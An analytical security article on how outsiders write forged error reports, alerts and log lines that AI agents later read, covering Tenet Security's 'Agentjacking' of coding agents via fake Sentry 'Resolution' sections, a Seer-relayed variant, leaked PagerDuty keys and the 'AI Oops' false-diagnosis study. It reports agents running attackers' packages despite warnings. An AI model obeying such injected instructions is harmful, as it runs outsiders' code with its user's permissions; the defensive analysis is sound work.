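# Public ingest surfaces as a way into AI agents: frontend DSNs, integration keys and service-desk portals

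## What a public ingest surface is, and what changed when agents began to read it

A public ingest surface is an endpoint, form or address through which people outside an organisation can write records into its internal systems. Most organisations deliberately run several, such as a contact form or the address to which a shop's web page reports crashes in customers' browsers. For a long time, only employees and the occasional filtering script read these records. Now AI agents read them too. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it look things up, edit files or run programs. An outsider who can write to the surface can therefore send text to software that has an employee's access.

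A web shop, for example, loads a library from Sentry, a service that collects error reports, into its checkout page. When a customer types an address that the code can't handle, the script crashes, and the library sends Sentry the error message, the chain of function calls that led to the failure and some details about the browser. Sentry files this as an issue in the shop's project, alongside a few dozen others. Later, a developer asks a coding agent to clear the queue. The agent reads the unresolved issues, opens the shop's source code and starts proposing fixes. This is the intended use, and one of the sample requests that Sentry suggests to people who connect an agent is to find all unresolved crashes in an app.

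The text that the agent read on Monday came from a machine outside the shop's control, and Sentry had little means of checking that a crash had really happened there. No one attacked anything in this story, but an outsider could have written the report by hand. That would have made it a forged record, which is an error report, alert, log line or ticket that an outsider writes to influence the person or software that reads it. Forged records arrive through the same channel as real ones.

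### Keys that can only write

The shop gives the library in its checkout page a DSN (Data Source Name), which the library uses to send error reports to a Sentry project. According to Sentry's *Data Source Name (DSN)*, a DSN consists of a protocol, a public key, a server address and a project identifier. The format still has room for a secret key, but Sentry describes that part as effectively deprecated. A secret key in the checkout page would not stay secret, because the code runs on the visitor's computer, where any visitor can open it and find the DSN. Anyone who has the DSN can send events to the project but can't read any.

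Other monitoring companies use the same arrangement. Datadog issues API keys for servers and separate, write-only client tokens for browser and mobile monitoring. A client token ships inside the application, so users can see it. Datadog's *API and Application Keys* explains that an API key in a browser app would be exposed to everyone who runs the app. Splunk's browser tokens are also visible to users, which Splunk's *Visibility of RUM tokens* attributes to a limitation of the whole industry. That seems fair, since a page can't report from a stranger's browser without giving that browser some means of reporting.

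An integration key lets a monitoring tool open alerts in an alerting service such as PagerDuty, which then notifies the engineer on duty. The key sits on servers and should stay private, though a PagerDuty community thread, *Is integration key really a secret?*, describes such keys as sensitive but not secret. Colleagues may see them, but nobody should share them publicly or check them into a GitHub repository. The user who asked had noticed that the setup guide for Amazon's CloudWatch monitoring told readers to paste the key, as part of a URL, into a field that anyone with console access could read. Keys handled this way will sometimes leak, and PagerDuty's *Services and Integrations* includes steps for replacing a compromised key.

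Some surfaces need no key. A service-desk portal, for example, is a web page where customers or the public file tickets that staff handle in an internal system. A support e-mail address can also receive tickets. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) notes that companies often connect Zendesk, which handles customer support, to the ticket tracker Jira so that incoming e-mails automatically become tickets.

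Cloud storage logs are also a public ingest surface, though an easily overlooked one because they were not set up to collect public input. Anyone who requests a file chooses the file name in the request and the user-agent string that identifies their program, and the provider copies both into its logs word for word. Manivannan and Alharthi (2026) conclude in *Agentic Cloud Decoys* that adversaries therefore write part of what cloud logs contain.

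### Why publishing such a key looked safe

The argument for leaving these keys in public view is that a holder can learn nothing from them. Sentry calls DSNs "safe to keep public" because they let a holder submit events but give no read access. Its support article *My DSN key is publicly visible is this a security vulnerability* concludes that there is no vulnerability because a stranger with a DSN cannot read, modify or delete data. Datadog's *Real User Monitoring Data Security* similarly says that a client token carries "no risk of data loss" because it only sends data.

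The remaining risk was nuisance. Someone might flood the project with junk, use up the customer's paid event quota, or set off a false alarm. According to a reply in Sentry's forum thread *DSN private/public*, unwanted events are the worst outcome, and every analytics service has this problem. In another thread, Sentry conceded that it could not prevent such spam automatically, but said it had not heard of the spam causing a practical problem. Customers complained far more about genuine crashes that nobody cared about, such as thousands of events from Windows XP. For the rare bad case, vendors let customers block IP addresses and replace the key. Datadog also describes an authenticated proxy, a server that keeps the real token hidden and forwards data only from signed-in users.

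This argument about confidentiality is still sound, but it assumes, without saying so, that a person will read a bogus crash report and dismiss it.

Even before agents read tickets, an outsider's ticket could harm the people who handled it. In April 2010 attackers posted an issue to the Apache Software Foundation's public Jira with a shortened link that hid a cross-site scripting attack, meaning script that runs in the reader's browser under the reader's login. Several administrators clicked the link. According to Willison's 2010 summary of the incident report, the attackers got Jira administrator credentials, collected passwords and eventually gained full control of the machine. The attack relied on a flaw in how Jira handled web pages, which developers can fix more easily than the flaw that agents introduce.

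### A reader that acts, with someone else's permissions

An agent reaches the Sentry queue through a connector, software that lets an agent read or act in another system. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which a service can offer its data and functions to any compatible agent. Sentry runs its own MCP server. Once a developer signs in with an existing Sentry account and grants the permissions, the agent can search errors, open issues, create projects and new DSNs, and start Sentry's own repair agent. If the developer runs the server locally, Sentry asks for an access token that can read and write projects, teams and events. A coding agent can usually access more than Sentry, since it works on the developer's machine, with the source code and any credentials stored there.

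Unlike the human readers before it, an agent may follow instructions in a record, and it does so with the permissions of the person who started it.

The second half of this is an old problem in computer security, known as the confused deputy. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler there and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the bills. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one it was using for a given write.

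An agent working through the crash queue is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, except that an outsider can influence more of what it does. Hardy's customer could supply only a file name, which told the compiler where to write, but the agent may take both an action and its target from the text of a crash report.

Security people call this indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that an agent reads while doing a task for someone else. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. His essay, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, mostly explains why the usual fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into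 a form field and the database runs them. Programmers solved that with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the customer's input to the database separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no separate channel for commands. It receives one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next one. The developer's request, the supplier's standing instructions and the stranger's crash report are all in that sequence, "glued together", as Willison (2025) puts it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

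Developers can mark the untrusted part of the input, train models to give it less weight, or put a detector in front of the model. David C expects such measures to make attacks less likely but doubts that any will rule them out. Hardy could fix his compiler by having the user pass it the right to write a particular file along with the file's name, so that the compiler no longer used its own authority to carry out the user's request. David C thinks nothing equivalent can be done inside a model, which he calls "inherently confusable", and that designers should instead limit what the system around it can do.

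Crash reports make the separation even harder. A model would lose nothing by ignoring every instruction in a CV, because a CV has no legitimate reason to contain any. But the developer has asked the agent to act on the error report, and real reports often suggest a fix, such as installing a missing package or changing a setting. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes forged Sentry errors that got coding agents to run an attacker's code. Its claim that an agent, unlike a developer, cannot verify whether an error really occurred is probably too strong, since an agent with access to the source code could check whether the failing function exists. However, nothing requires the agent to check, and a careful forger would name a function that exists.

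### The lethal trifecta, and what it leaves out

The "lethal trifecta", which Willison described in June 2025, is the best-known test for whether an agent is open to this sort of attack. An agent is in danger if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and some way to communicate with the outside. The web shop's agent plausibly has all three: the source code and the keys stored with it, the crash reports, and the ability to make web requests. Anything that lets data out is an exfiltration path, even loading an image from an address the attacker chose, because the address itself can contain the stolen text. Willison (2025) also discussed an attack that Cato Networks demonstrated on Atlassian's connector, in which the data got out through a reply on the attacker's own support ticket.

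The test is useful because it doesn't require guessing how often a model will fall for a trick. Willison thinks poorly of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He thinks the only reliable prevention is to remove one of the three conditions, and that the route for sending data out is generally the easiest to remove (Willison, 2025). Vendors have mostly removed that route when researchers reported holes in their products. They can't do so for a customer who combines connectors from different companies, as MCP encourages people to do.

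But the trifecta tests only for data theft. An agent can also do harm without leaking data, by deleting a source code branch, closing a genuine alarm or running a stranger's program. An agent that can run a stranger's program very likely has a way to exfiltrate data too, even if its list of tools doesn't suggest one. Willison acknowledged the gap in November 2025, in a post carried by Glama (2025), and welcomed Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" as a way to fill it. Meta's version, quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two*, also has three properties: untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. Under the rule, an agent that needs all three within one session should not run without supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

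Changing state is the important addition, but counting how many of the three properties an agent has can still mislead. An agent that reads incoming alerts and can mark them as resolved arguably sees nothing private, so it has only two. Yet a forged alert could persuade it to resolve a real one, which might leave the company with an overnight outage. A security team does better to trace the outsider's text from submission to the harmful act and ask what has to be true at each step.

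### The four conditions of a complete path

1. An outsider can write. There is a DSN in the page, a leaked integration key, an open portal, or a log that records what visitors send.

2. The text survives storage and display. Services shorten fields, filter events and strip formatting, and a connector may pass on only some of what they have stored. Manivannan and Alharthi recommend sorting every record into fields that the provider generated and fields that the client supplied, and shortening, escaping and labelling the client's part before a model sees it. This is not yet common practice. Manivannan and Alharthi compare six earlier systems, most of them for analysing logs or responding to incidents, and find none that treats its telemetry as untrusted; their own prototype implements only part of the scheme.

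3. An agent reads it, because an employee asked it to or because it runs on a schedule. A team can establish this much on its own systems with a marker test, in which it submits a harmless, unique string from outside and traces it to the agents that read it.

4. The agent can do something that matters. The measure of this is the blast radius: everything that could be read, changed or run if the agent obeyed a forged record. David C recommends assuming the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

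The list does not require the model to fall for the trick. Whether it does varies with the model, the wording and the attempt, and an attacker with a public key can try many times, so a cautious team assumes that one attempt will work. The four conditions are more a matter of configuration, and removing any one of them blocks the attack. The web shop can hardly stop its customers' browsers from reporting crashes, but it can choose which fields of a report reach the agent, or limit the agent that reads the reports to drafting a summary. David C passes on a rule of thumb for the fourth condition, which came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An agent reading a crash report from an unknown browser would therefore have only a stranger's privileges.

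## How forged Sentry error reports reached coding agents

In June 2026 Tenet Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, reported that an outsider could use Sentry to get coding agents at real organisations to run the outsider's code. Its researchers had sent forged crash reports to Sentry projects. When developers asked their coding agents to deal with open errors, some of the agents ran a program that Tenet had supplied. Tenet told Sentry on 3 June, published its findings on 9 June and called the technique "Agentjacking".

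The weakness was reported before it had its current name. In February, the software security company Snyk (2026) audited a third-party add-on that fetches Sentry data for agents, and warned that event messages and other user-generated text could carry instructions. Snyk rated the risk as medium. Tenet added evidence that agents at working companies obey such text. Nearly all of that evidence comes from Tenet itself, so the figures should be treated more cautiously than they were in most of the news coverage.

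### What the sender controls

The attacker takes the DSN from a company's web page and uses it to send Sentry a single event, just as the library in a customer's browser does after a crash.

The sender fills in almost every field of the report. HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code* lists the message, tags, context, extra data, user information and stack trace (the chain of function calls) among them. The sender also writes the breadcrumbs, a record of what the program did just before the error, and the fingerprint, which Sentry uses to group similar events into one issue.

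Tenet put its text into the message and into the names of context entries. A context entry has a name and a value, such as "browser" and "Firefox". The sender chooses both, though a programmer guarding against hostile input will probably think of the value first.

The Hacker News (2026) describes the text in both places as "carefully formatted markdown". Markdown uses ordinary characters to format plain text; a hash sign at the start of a line, for example, makes a heading. The formatting matters because Sentry's MCP server answers an agent's query with a structured document that includes text from the event. If that text contains heading marks, the document gains a heading that the agent can't reliably tell from one Sentry wrote.

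Tenet Security used this to forge a "Resolution" section with the headings, tables and code blocks that genuine guidance might have. According to The Hacker News, the result was "visually identical" to Sentry's template. Tenet claims that the structure matched too. A language model doesn't see the page, but it would pick up the structure from the characters it receives.

The forged report therefore contained both a fake crash and a fake remedy. Agents probably complied mainly because of the remedy. A model that has learned to be wary of odd commands in an error message might still follow what looks like the error tracker's own recommendation, particularly when a developer has just asked for a fix.

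### From a routine request to a running program

The forged report has no effect until someone at the company asks an agent to work on the errors. The request can be as ordinary as "fix unresolved Sentry issues". The agent queries Sentry through the connector and receives the forged issue, which includes a command under "Resolution" that supposedly diagnoses the problem.

In Tenet's test, the command downloaded and ran a package from npm, the public registry for JavaScript code. Developers do this all the time, so the command would not have looked unusual in a terminal. Hackread's *Agentjacking* explains that a malicious package could have used all the permissions of the developer's local account. According to Tenet, this would have given it access to data such as cloud keys, Git credentials and the addresses of private code repositories.

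The attacker never connects to the company's machines. The forged event goes to Sentry, the company's own agent fetches it, and the package comes from npm. Tenet therefore claims that the attack is invisible to every security control, which is plainly true of some controls. A web application firewall, for example, filters requests to the company's own site, so it never receives an event that the attacker sends to Sentry.

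The claim is weaker for endpoint detection, the software that watches a company's computers for suspicious behaviour, because the last step happens on one of those computers. Tenet argues that endpoint detection finds nothing there because every action is authorised. But Tenet used a harmless package, which examined the machine and reported back to Tenet. Security software that let this package pass might well also miss one that copies cloud keys and sends them to an unfamiliar server, but someone would have to test that separately.

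### What the exposure figures count

Tenet found at least 2,388 organisations with DSNs that it considered open to forged events. HEAL Security reports that Tenet found them by reading the code of public websites and searching public indexes, and that 71 of them, about 3%, appear in Tranco's ranking of the top million websites. Some of the rest will be small businesses or hobby projects, although a large company can also run an obscure site.

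The 2,388 organisations counted would be about 1.7% of the 140,000 that Sentry claims as users. Many of the rest presumably publish DSNs as well. The count is neither an estimate of how many organisations are exposed nor an upper limit on that number.

More importantly, an exposed DSN meets only the first of the four conditions. The project behind it may be inactive. The team may read its issues in a browser without an agent, or use an agent that can summarise errors but can't run commands. There is some doubt about even the first condition, because HEAL Security calls the search passive, and a passive search can find a DSN but can't confirm that Sentry still accepts events sent with it. Confirming that would require sending one. The 2,388 are best read as organisations where a stranger could try the attack, not as organisations where it would have succeeded.

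Tenet also reports more than 100 cases in which an agent acted on an injected error and the test package ran. This is much stronger evidence than its first figure, because each confirmed case requires all four conditions to hold.

The accounts differ slightly in what they count: Tenet's summary counts agents, HEAL Security counts cases, and Hackread counts organisations. These totals would differ if one company had several agents. HEAL Security lists a Fortune 500 cloud company, a large hosting provider, makers of scientific software, start-ups and individual developers among those affected. TechSpective (2026) mentions an agent at a company worth roughly $250 billion. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* reports that one injection compromised all of that company's coding agents. Neither TechSpective nor Hackread supports this, and it looks like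 a misreading.

A signal from the package proves that the package ran, but not that a coding agent ran it. A developer could have followed the fake advice by hand, and automated scanners download new packages from public registries and run them to look for malware. Tenet calls the agent executions confirmed. Its package examined environment variables (settings that a program inherits from whatever launched it), which can reveal that a coding agent ran it. Tenet could plausibly have used these to tell the cases apart, but neither HEAL Security nor Hackread explains how it did so.

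If Tenet sent forged events to all 2,388 organisations, which none of these accounts states, then 100 successes would be about 4%. The share with a complete path would be at least that high, since an agent that never opened the issue during the test would have sent no signal. Even a low success rate is enough for an attacker, because each attempt takes almost no effort. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* points out that an attacker could inject one crafted report into thousands of projects at once.

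Hackread reports that Tenet's validation period ended on 17 June, eight days after the date on the Tenet post that gives both figures. Tenet may have revised the post later or continued testing after publishing it.

### The 85% success rate

The most quoted figure is an 85% success rate against the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It is also the hardest to interpret, because accounts differ on what the 85% is a percentage of.

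The Hacker News reports that Tenet tested the attack against more than 100 organisations and succeeded 85% of the time, which would make 100 or so the number of attempts. But Tenet's summary gives the same figure for agents that acted on the injected errors. If 100 successes were 85% of the total, Tenet would have made about 118 attempts, and nearly every target would have had an agent that read the forged issue. That is hard to believe of organisations found through their web pages.

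Pinggy, a company that makes software for developers, instead attributes the 85% to set-ups in which the agent's standing instructions were to distrust whatever came through connectors and to run no external command without confirmation. If so, the 85% is the rate for agents that had been warned, and the rate for unwarned agents might be higher.

The field test could hardly have produced a percentage, because the package contacts Tenet only when it runs. Tenet receives no signal from an agent that reads the forged report and declines to act, or from one that never opens the report. To count refusals, Tenet would have to watch the agents, which in practice means running them on its own machines. So the 85% most likely comes from trials in Tenet's own environment, and the 100-odd executions from a separate count in the field. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes the rate to "controlled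 tests", which would fit, although Tenet uses much the same phrase for the field cases.

Even as a laboratory result, the 85% figure lacks details needed to use it. The Hacker News, Infosecurity Magazine and Hackread name the products, and Hackread adds that the attack worked on Windows, on macOS and in automated cloud pipelines. None gives the model versions, the number of trials or how the successes divided among the products. Versions matter because companies replace their models every few months, and Cursor lets users choose among models from several makers. An average over three products could also hide large differences between them, such as the attack nearly always working on one and often failing on another.

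The approval settings matter at least as much. A coding agent can require the developer's approval before it runs a command, or it can run commands approved in advance without a prompt. In an automated pipeline, there may be no one to give approval. A "success" might therefore mean that the agent ran the program without a prompt or that a person approved the command when the agent proposed it. To prevent the first outcome, a team would change the agent's permissions. The second is partly a problem of what the developer sees on the approval screen.

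Tenet tested one obvious defence, which was to tell agents in their prompts to ignore untrusted data. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agents still ran the program. This is believable, since the forged "Resolution" section was designed to look like trusted data. CPO Magazine reports that agents always obeyed the forged instructions and that the warning had no effect, but this can't be quite right if some 15% of attempts failed. It also reports that agents in sandboxes obeyed, which is not very surprising because a sandbox restricts what a command can reach and doesn't affect whether the agent issues it.

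The exact success rate matters little when deciding whether to defend against the attack. Even if the true rate were 30% rather than the published 85%, an attacker who sent five differently worded reports would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent (they wouldn't be entirely, since the same model would read all five). But the published figure is close to useless for choosing between agents or judging whether a newer model has improved.

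The coverage restates Tenet's results without independently replicating them, and the best-known follow-up, in August, also came from Tenet. Other sources, including an earlier warning from Snyk, support the mechanism, but the success rate comes only from Tenet. CPO Magazine reported that it was unclear whether criminals had used the technique.

### A test on other people's machines

Tenet describes its testing as controlled, but although it controlled the package, the machines belonged to other people. Infosecurity Magazine refers to "real-world targets", and Hackread reports that assistants at more than 100 organisations ran Tenet's code. At least one later retelling describes these organisations as "consenting", but Tenet does not claim this in its own summary. Prior consent would also be odd, because Tenet found its candidates by searching public web pages.

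According to HEAL Security, which gives the fullest account, the package looked for sensitive material in environment variables, checked the sizes of configuration files for Amazon's cloud and for Docker (a tool that runs software in isolated containers), and inspected the machine's network interfaces. It then sent what HEAL Security calls "scoped exposure metadata" to a server that Tenet ran. The requests carried headers marking them as a security scan for responsible disclosure, so an administrator who noticed the traffic could have worked out its purpose. The developer would have learned less, since a Tenet caption reproduced by HEAL Security describes a victim who saw only benign diagnostics.

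The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI 程式開發工具 Claude Code 遭「代理劫持」 數千企業資料恐外洩* (2026) reports that in one hijacked Claude Code environment the researchers found a live AWS secret key and the addresses of private repositories. This is hard to reconcile with HEAL Security's description of the package. A package that recorded only file sizes and the presence of secrets could not have shown that a key was live, and would not have collected repository addresses. Either the package collected more than the description suggests, or the detail changed in the retelling. The second is quite possible, because the article also calls Sentry a security company and expands MCP as "multi-cloud platform".

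Tenet had a reasonable case for testing in the field. Trials on its own machines would have shown that a forged report can fool an agent, but not that large companies had connected their error queues to agents able to run commands. Tenet showed this with a harmless package, and those companies were better off learning it from Tenet than from an attacker.

However, Tenet ran a program on computers whose owners had apparently not agreed to it, examined their settings and sent the results outside. In many countries the legality of such a test depends on the owner's permission, and good intentions may not be enough. A mistake in the package could also have disrupted an automated pipeline that Tenet knew nothing about. A better design would have been to ask volunteers to let Tenet send forged events to their real projects, with their usual agents and settings. The count would have been smaller,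 but Tenet could also have observed the refusals, which would have given the success rate a clear denominator.

Hardly anyone seems to have publicly debated whether the testers had permission. The Hacker News, Hackread and The Next Web all describe the testing but don't discuss permission.

Tenet's name for the attack, the "Authorized Intent Chain", somewhat obscures the issue. Every action was authorised in the sense that the login and permission systems had no reason to block it. The developer had allowed the agent to run commands to fix errors, but nobody at the company had allowed Tenet to choose the command. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, in which the agent used the developer's permission to carry out Tenet's instruction.

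### Who should fix it

Sentry acknowledged Tenet's report but declined to change the design, calling the problem "technically not defensible". According to HEAL Security, Sentry left the problem to model makers and suggested that they add middleware to screen text before the model acts on it. Tenet made Sentry's response public, and the news accounts quote no Sentry spokesperson, so Sentry's fuller reasoning is missing.

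Sentry added a filter that blocks one string in all customers' events. Hackread identifies the string as the validation text from Tenet's test. The filter stops people who copy that test exactly, but not someone who changes the blocked wording.

Tenet published six days after reporting the issue to Sentry. Security researchers often give a vendor 90 days so that customers can get a fix before attackers learn the details. If Sentry had declined to fix it by then, waiting longer would probably have helped little.

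Tenet and Sentry may disagree less than The Next Web suggests when it describes a dispute in which nobody wants to take responsibility for the fix. Tenet's post blames an architectural flaw where Sentry's event intake meets its MCP server, which sounds like Sentry's to repair. But the same post calls the failure to separate data from instructions "a limitation of the models themselves" that no patch will remove, and Hackread reports that Tenet, too, considers a fix on Sentry's platform difficult. Tenet concludes that the only place left to address the problem is the agent's runtime, when the agent is about to act. That may be correct, but Tenet also serves that part of the market, and it released a free hardening tool for Claude Code and Cursor along with its findings.

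On the intake of events, Sentry has the better argument, because public web pages have to report crashes without a secret.

In the connector, however, Sentry decides how the event's text reaches the agent. It could neutralise formatting characters so that a message can't create headings. It could also put everything the browser supplied in a clearly marked block, much as Manivannan and Alharthi recommend for cloud logs, or leave some fields out. Redpanda's own connector for Sentry, documented in *Agentic Data Plane*, already omits the user and request context from each event. It still forwards tags word for word, though, and Redpanda warns that these can contain values supplied by users. Redpanda's connector is also read-only, which protects the Sentry project from changes but would not have stopped Tenet's attack, because the harmful command ran in the developer's terminal and needed no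 write access to Sentry.

The forged heading is the part of the attack that resembles SQL injection, and it has a similar fix, because software can keep the sender's text from becoming part of the document's structure. The instruction would still be in the text, though, and a model might obey it anyway. Tenet found that agents ignored warnings in their prompts, which suggests that labels alone would not be enough. It is unclear how much better formatting would help, because the reported results don't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the forged heading. A trial could compare the same command under a fake "Resolution" heading and as plain text inside a marked block, to show how much of the 85% Sentry could remove by changing its connector.

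The makers of coding agents are also partly responsible. They decide whether a command that came from a connector's reply needs fresh approval, and they can apply that rule to every connector. Sentry can fix only its own connector, and The Next Web notes that support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation have the same weakness.

Tenet's follow-up, presented on 9 August at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, makes it harder for Sentry to leave the problem to others. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that the researchers used Seer, Sentry's own AI, as a go-between. Seer read the forged report and adopted the attacker's fake fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent then accepted that conclusion and ran the malicious code. Labelling the original event fields would have helped little here, because the coding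 agent received the text from Sentry's own product. Sentry may not be able to stop outside models from obeying a crash report, but it controls what Seer reads and which fixes Seer may recommend.

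## Alerting keys, monitoring tokens and server logs

Alerting services, browser monitoring, product analytics and server logs all store text from outsiders and pass it to agents, as Sentry does. They differ in what an outsider needs in order to write to them. Browser monitoring and analytics use published keys, like Sentry. Alerting services use private keys, which sometimes leak, and server logs require no key.

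The usual response to a misused key is to rotate it by issuing a new key and switching off the old one. This works for a leaked private key, but it does almost nothing for a published key and doesn't apply to logs, which have no key.

### What rotation can and cannot end

If a script floods the web shop's Datadog account with junk, using the client token from the checkout page, the shop can stop the flood by replacing the token, because the script still has the old one. But the new token is in the new version of the page, where the script's author can copy it. Rotation therefore only delays a careless sender, and anyone who opens the page can still write to the account. In a mobile app, customers who haven't updated still run the version with the old token, so the shop also loses their crash reports as soon as it switches that token off.

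Rotating a private key does lock the outsider out. Private keys include PagerDuty's integration keys, the API keys servers use to send data to Datadog, and incoming webhook addresses. An incoming webhook is a long URL where a chat or ticketing system accepts messages from other software. The URL contains the secret, so anyone who has it can post. The shop also has to fix whatever caused the leak. If a build script printed the old key into a public log, it will print the new one there too.

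Rotating a key doesn't delete what an outsider has already written with it. A forged alert stays in the incident history, where an agent looking up similar past incidents can still find it.

A key's current location matters more than what its vendor intended. If a developer pastes a server API key into a checkout page's code, that key is public, and rotating it achieves nothing until the code changes.

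Logs are the hardest to close off. A web server typically records the requested path, the User-Agent header and the page the visitor claims to have come from, and the visitor's software can put anything in all three. Login pages often add the user names from failed attempts, so that security teams can see which accounts someone is guessing at. In cloud storage, as Manivannan and Alharthi point out, the client also chooses the prefixes and delimiters in a request to list files.

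Keeping the ingest key secret doesn't keep strangers' text out of the logs. The shop's servers may forward their logs with an API key that has never leaked, and a line in those logs may still contain a sentence that a stranger typed into the login form. The key only authenticates the server that sent the line, so it can't be used to identify who wrote the text.

### Which agents read the records

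The table covers seven products. Vendors rename keys and add AI features every few months, so a team should check each row against its own account.

| Product | What an outsider needs | Does the vendor treat it as public? | Free text the outsider controls | AI features that can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry | DSN | Yes | Almost every field of an error report | Seer, MCP server |
| Datadog browser monitoring | Client token | Yes; the server API key is private | Error messages, page addresses, custom attributes | Bits AI SRE, MCP server |
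| PostHog (product analytics) | Project API key, also called the project token | Yes | Event names, property names and values | PostHog AI, MCP server |
| New Relic browser monitoring | Browser key | It ships in the page; the server licence key is private | Error messages, page addresses, custom attributes | Autopilot |
| Dynatrace | Access token with permission to send data | No | Event titles and properties, log lines | SRE Agent |
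| PagerDuty | Integration key | No | Alert title, affected system, custom details, links | SRE Agent, MCP server, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent |
| Google Cloud request logs | Nothing | There is no key | Request path, User-Agent header | Gemini Cloud Assist |

Analytics events can also carry text, which the sender can put in the event's name or any of its properties. This is easy to overlook because people think of analytics as numbers. If a product manager asks an agent why sign-ups fell last week, the agent may read thousands of event properties.

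PagerDuty's integration key is private, and an outsider could do a lot with a leaked one. Windmill, a workflow platform that connects to PagerDuty, describes the key as the only credential the Events API needs. According to PagerDuty's *API Access Keys*, the key is a 32-character string tied to one service, and anyone with at least a Manager role can generate one. A reply in PagerDuty's forum thread *event api integration key does it need to be a secret?* advises a customer to save the key as a secret and keep it in an encrypted file or a secured document.

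The sender writes the alert's summary, which becomes its title. InfluxData, whose database can send alerts to PagerDuty, gives the limit as 1,024 characters. That's enough for a cause, a remedy and some supporting detail. The same key can submit change events, which record changes such as a new deployment. Apache Airflow's *Source code for airflow.providers.pagerduty.hooks.pagerduty_events* lists free-form details and links among the fields of a change event. A forger could therefore invent both an alarm and a deployment a few minutes earlier that seems to have caused it.

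The forum reply that calls the keys sensitive but not secret claims that they can't change anything on the platform. SailPoint's *PagerDuty Integration Key* seems to contradict this, as it describes a key that can acknowledge and resolve incidents as well as trigger them. To resolve an alert, the sender has to supply its deduplication key, a label PagerDuty uses to recognise repeated reports of the same problem. Some monitoring tools build that label from predictable parts, such as a host name and the type of fault, so a stranger with the integration key could guess the label and close a genuine alarm without involving an agent.

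PagerDuty's own agent is called SRE Agent (for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running) or Paige. PagerDuty's *Paige (SRE Agent)* describes it as taking in event data, logs and runbooks (written procedures for handling incidents) and then recommending what to do. PagerDuty's *Connectors, Tools, and Skills* explains that it can also query live logs and metrics, so its analysis rests on more than the alert itself. This protects against crude forgeries, such as a false alert about a full disk, because the agent can check the disk. It protects less well against an outsider who has also written to the logs that the agent consults.

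Alerting agents also differ from the coding agents in Tenet's attack because an incident can start them automatically. Tenet had to wait for a developer to ask about open errors. PagerDuty advertises that its agent gathers the data for a first assessment "the second an incident occurs". Dynatrace starts its agent when a problem matches the customer's filter, and the agent then posts a root cause and recommendations on the problem's page. Microsoft says its Azure SRE Agent picks up PagerDuty incidents within one to two minutes and acknowledges, resolves or escalates them according to the customer's plan. An outsider with a leaked PagerDuty key can thus choose when another company's agent starts work.

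The consequences depend on what the agent is allowed to do. New Relic describes Autopilot as a first filter for incoming notifications and leaves operational decisions to engineers, so the most likely harm is that it dismisses a real alert. Microsoft's agent either proposes fixes or resolves incidents by itself, depending on its run mode. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey research on such agents up to 28 August 2026. They find comparatively strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations or act without a person.

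### An attack by false diagnosis

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, released in August 2025, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues at RSAC Labs and George Mason University used forged telemetry to attack AI agents. Telemetry consists of logs, metrics (measurements over time) and traces, which follow a request from one service to the next. The agents read this data, work out why a system is failing and propose or carry out a repair. This work is called AIOps, short for AI for IT operations.

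The attacker has no key, no login and no knowledge of the agent. They can only use the public website and can't write to the logs directly, so they attack by causing errors. Applications tend to record a failed request together with the input that made it fail, because engineers need that input to find the bug.

The researchers automated this with two programs. The first, a crawler, recorded what the site's pages sent to the server and listed every place that accepted input. The second then sent malformed requests to those places, with the forged text in form fields, cookies and headers, and requested pages that didn't exist. In one run against a demonstration social network, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the forged text.

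The same requests triggered the alert that started the agent. The test systems raised this alert after more than 100 failed requests within a minute. The attacker therefore caused the incident and also planted an explanation for the agent to find.

The explanation gave a plausible cause for the errors and a repair that would follow from it. In Pasquini and colleagues' example, the forged text blamed missing-page errors on outdated web server software and recommended an upgrade from a package source that an attacker could control. The agent first checked several measurements. At its fifth step, it read the web server's logs, found the text inside an error message about an unknown user, and adopted both the cause and the repair.

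The agent also looked up the exact version of the server software, which the forged text hadn't mentioned, and put it in its report. An engineer who checked the version would have found it correct and might have taken that as support for the diagnosis. The researchers often saw agents add details like this, and they expect such details to make the false repair harder for a human reviewer or a second model to catch.

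The full experiment covered three demonstration applications: the social network, an online shop and a hotel booking site. It used two agent designs from the research benchmark AIOpsLab. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, while Flash also supervises the workflow and learns from past failures. Each ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker tried to add a malicious package source, downgrade a service to a version with known security holes, or weaken a security setting. Each combination of application, agent, model and goal had five runs, for a total of 180 trials.

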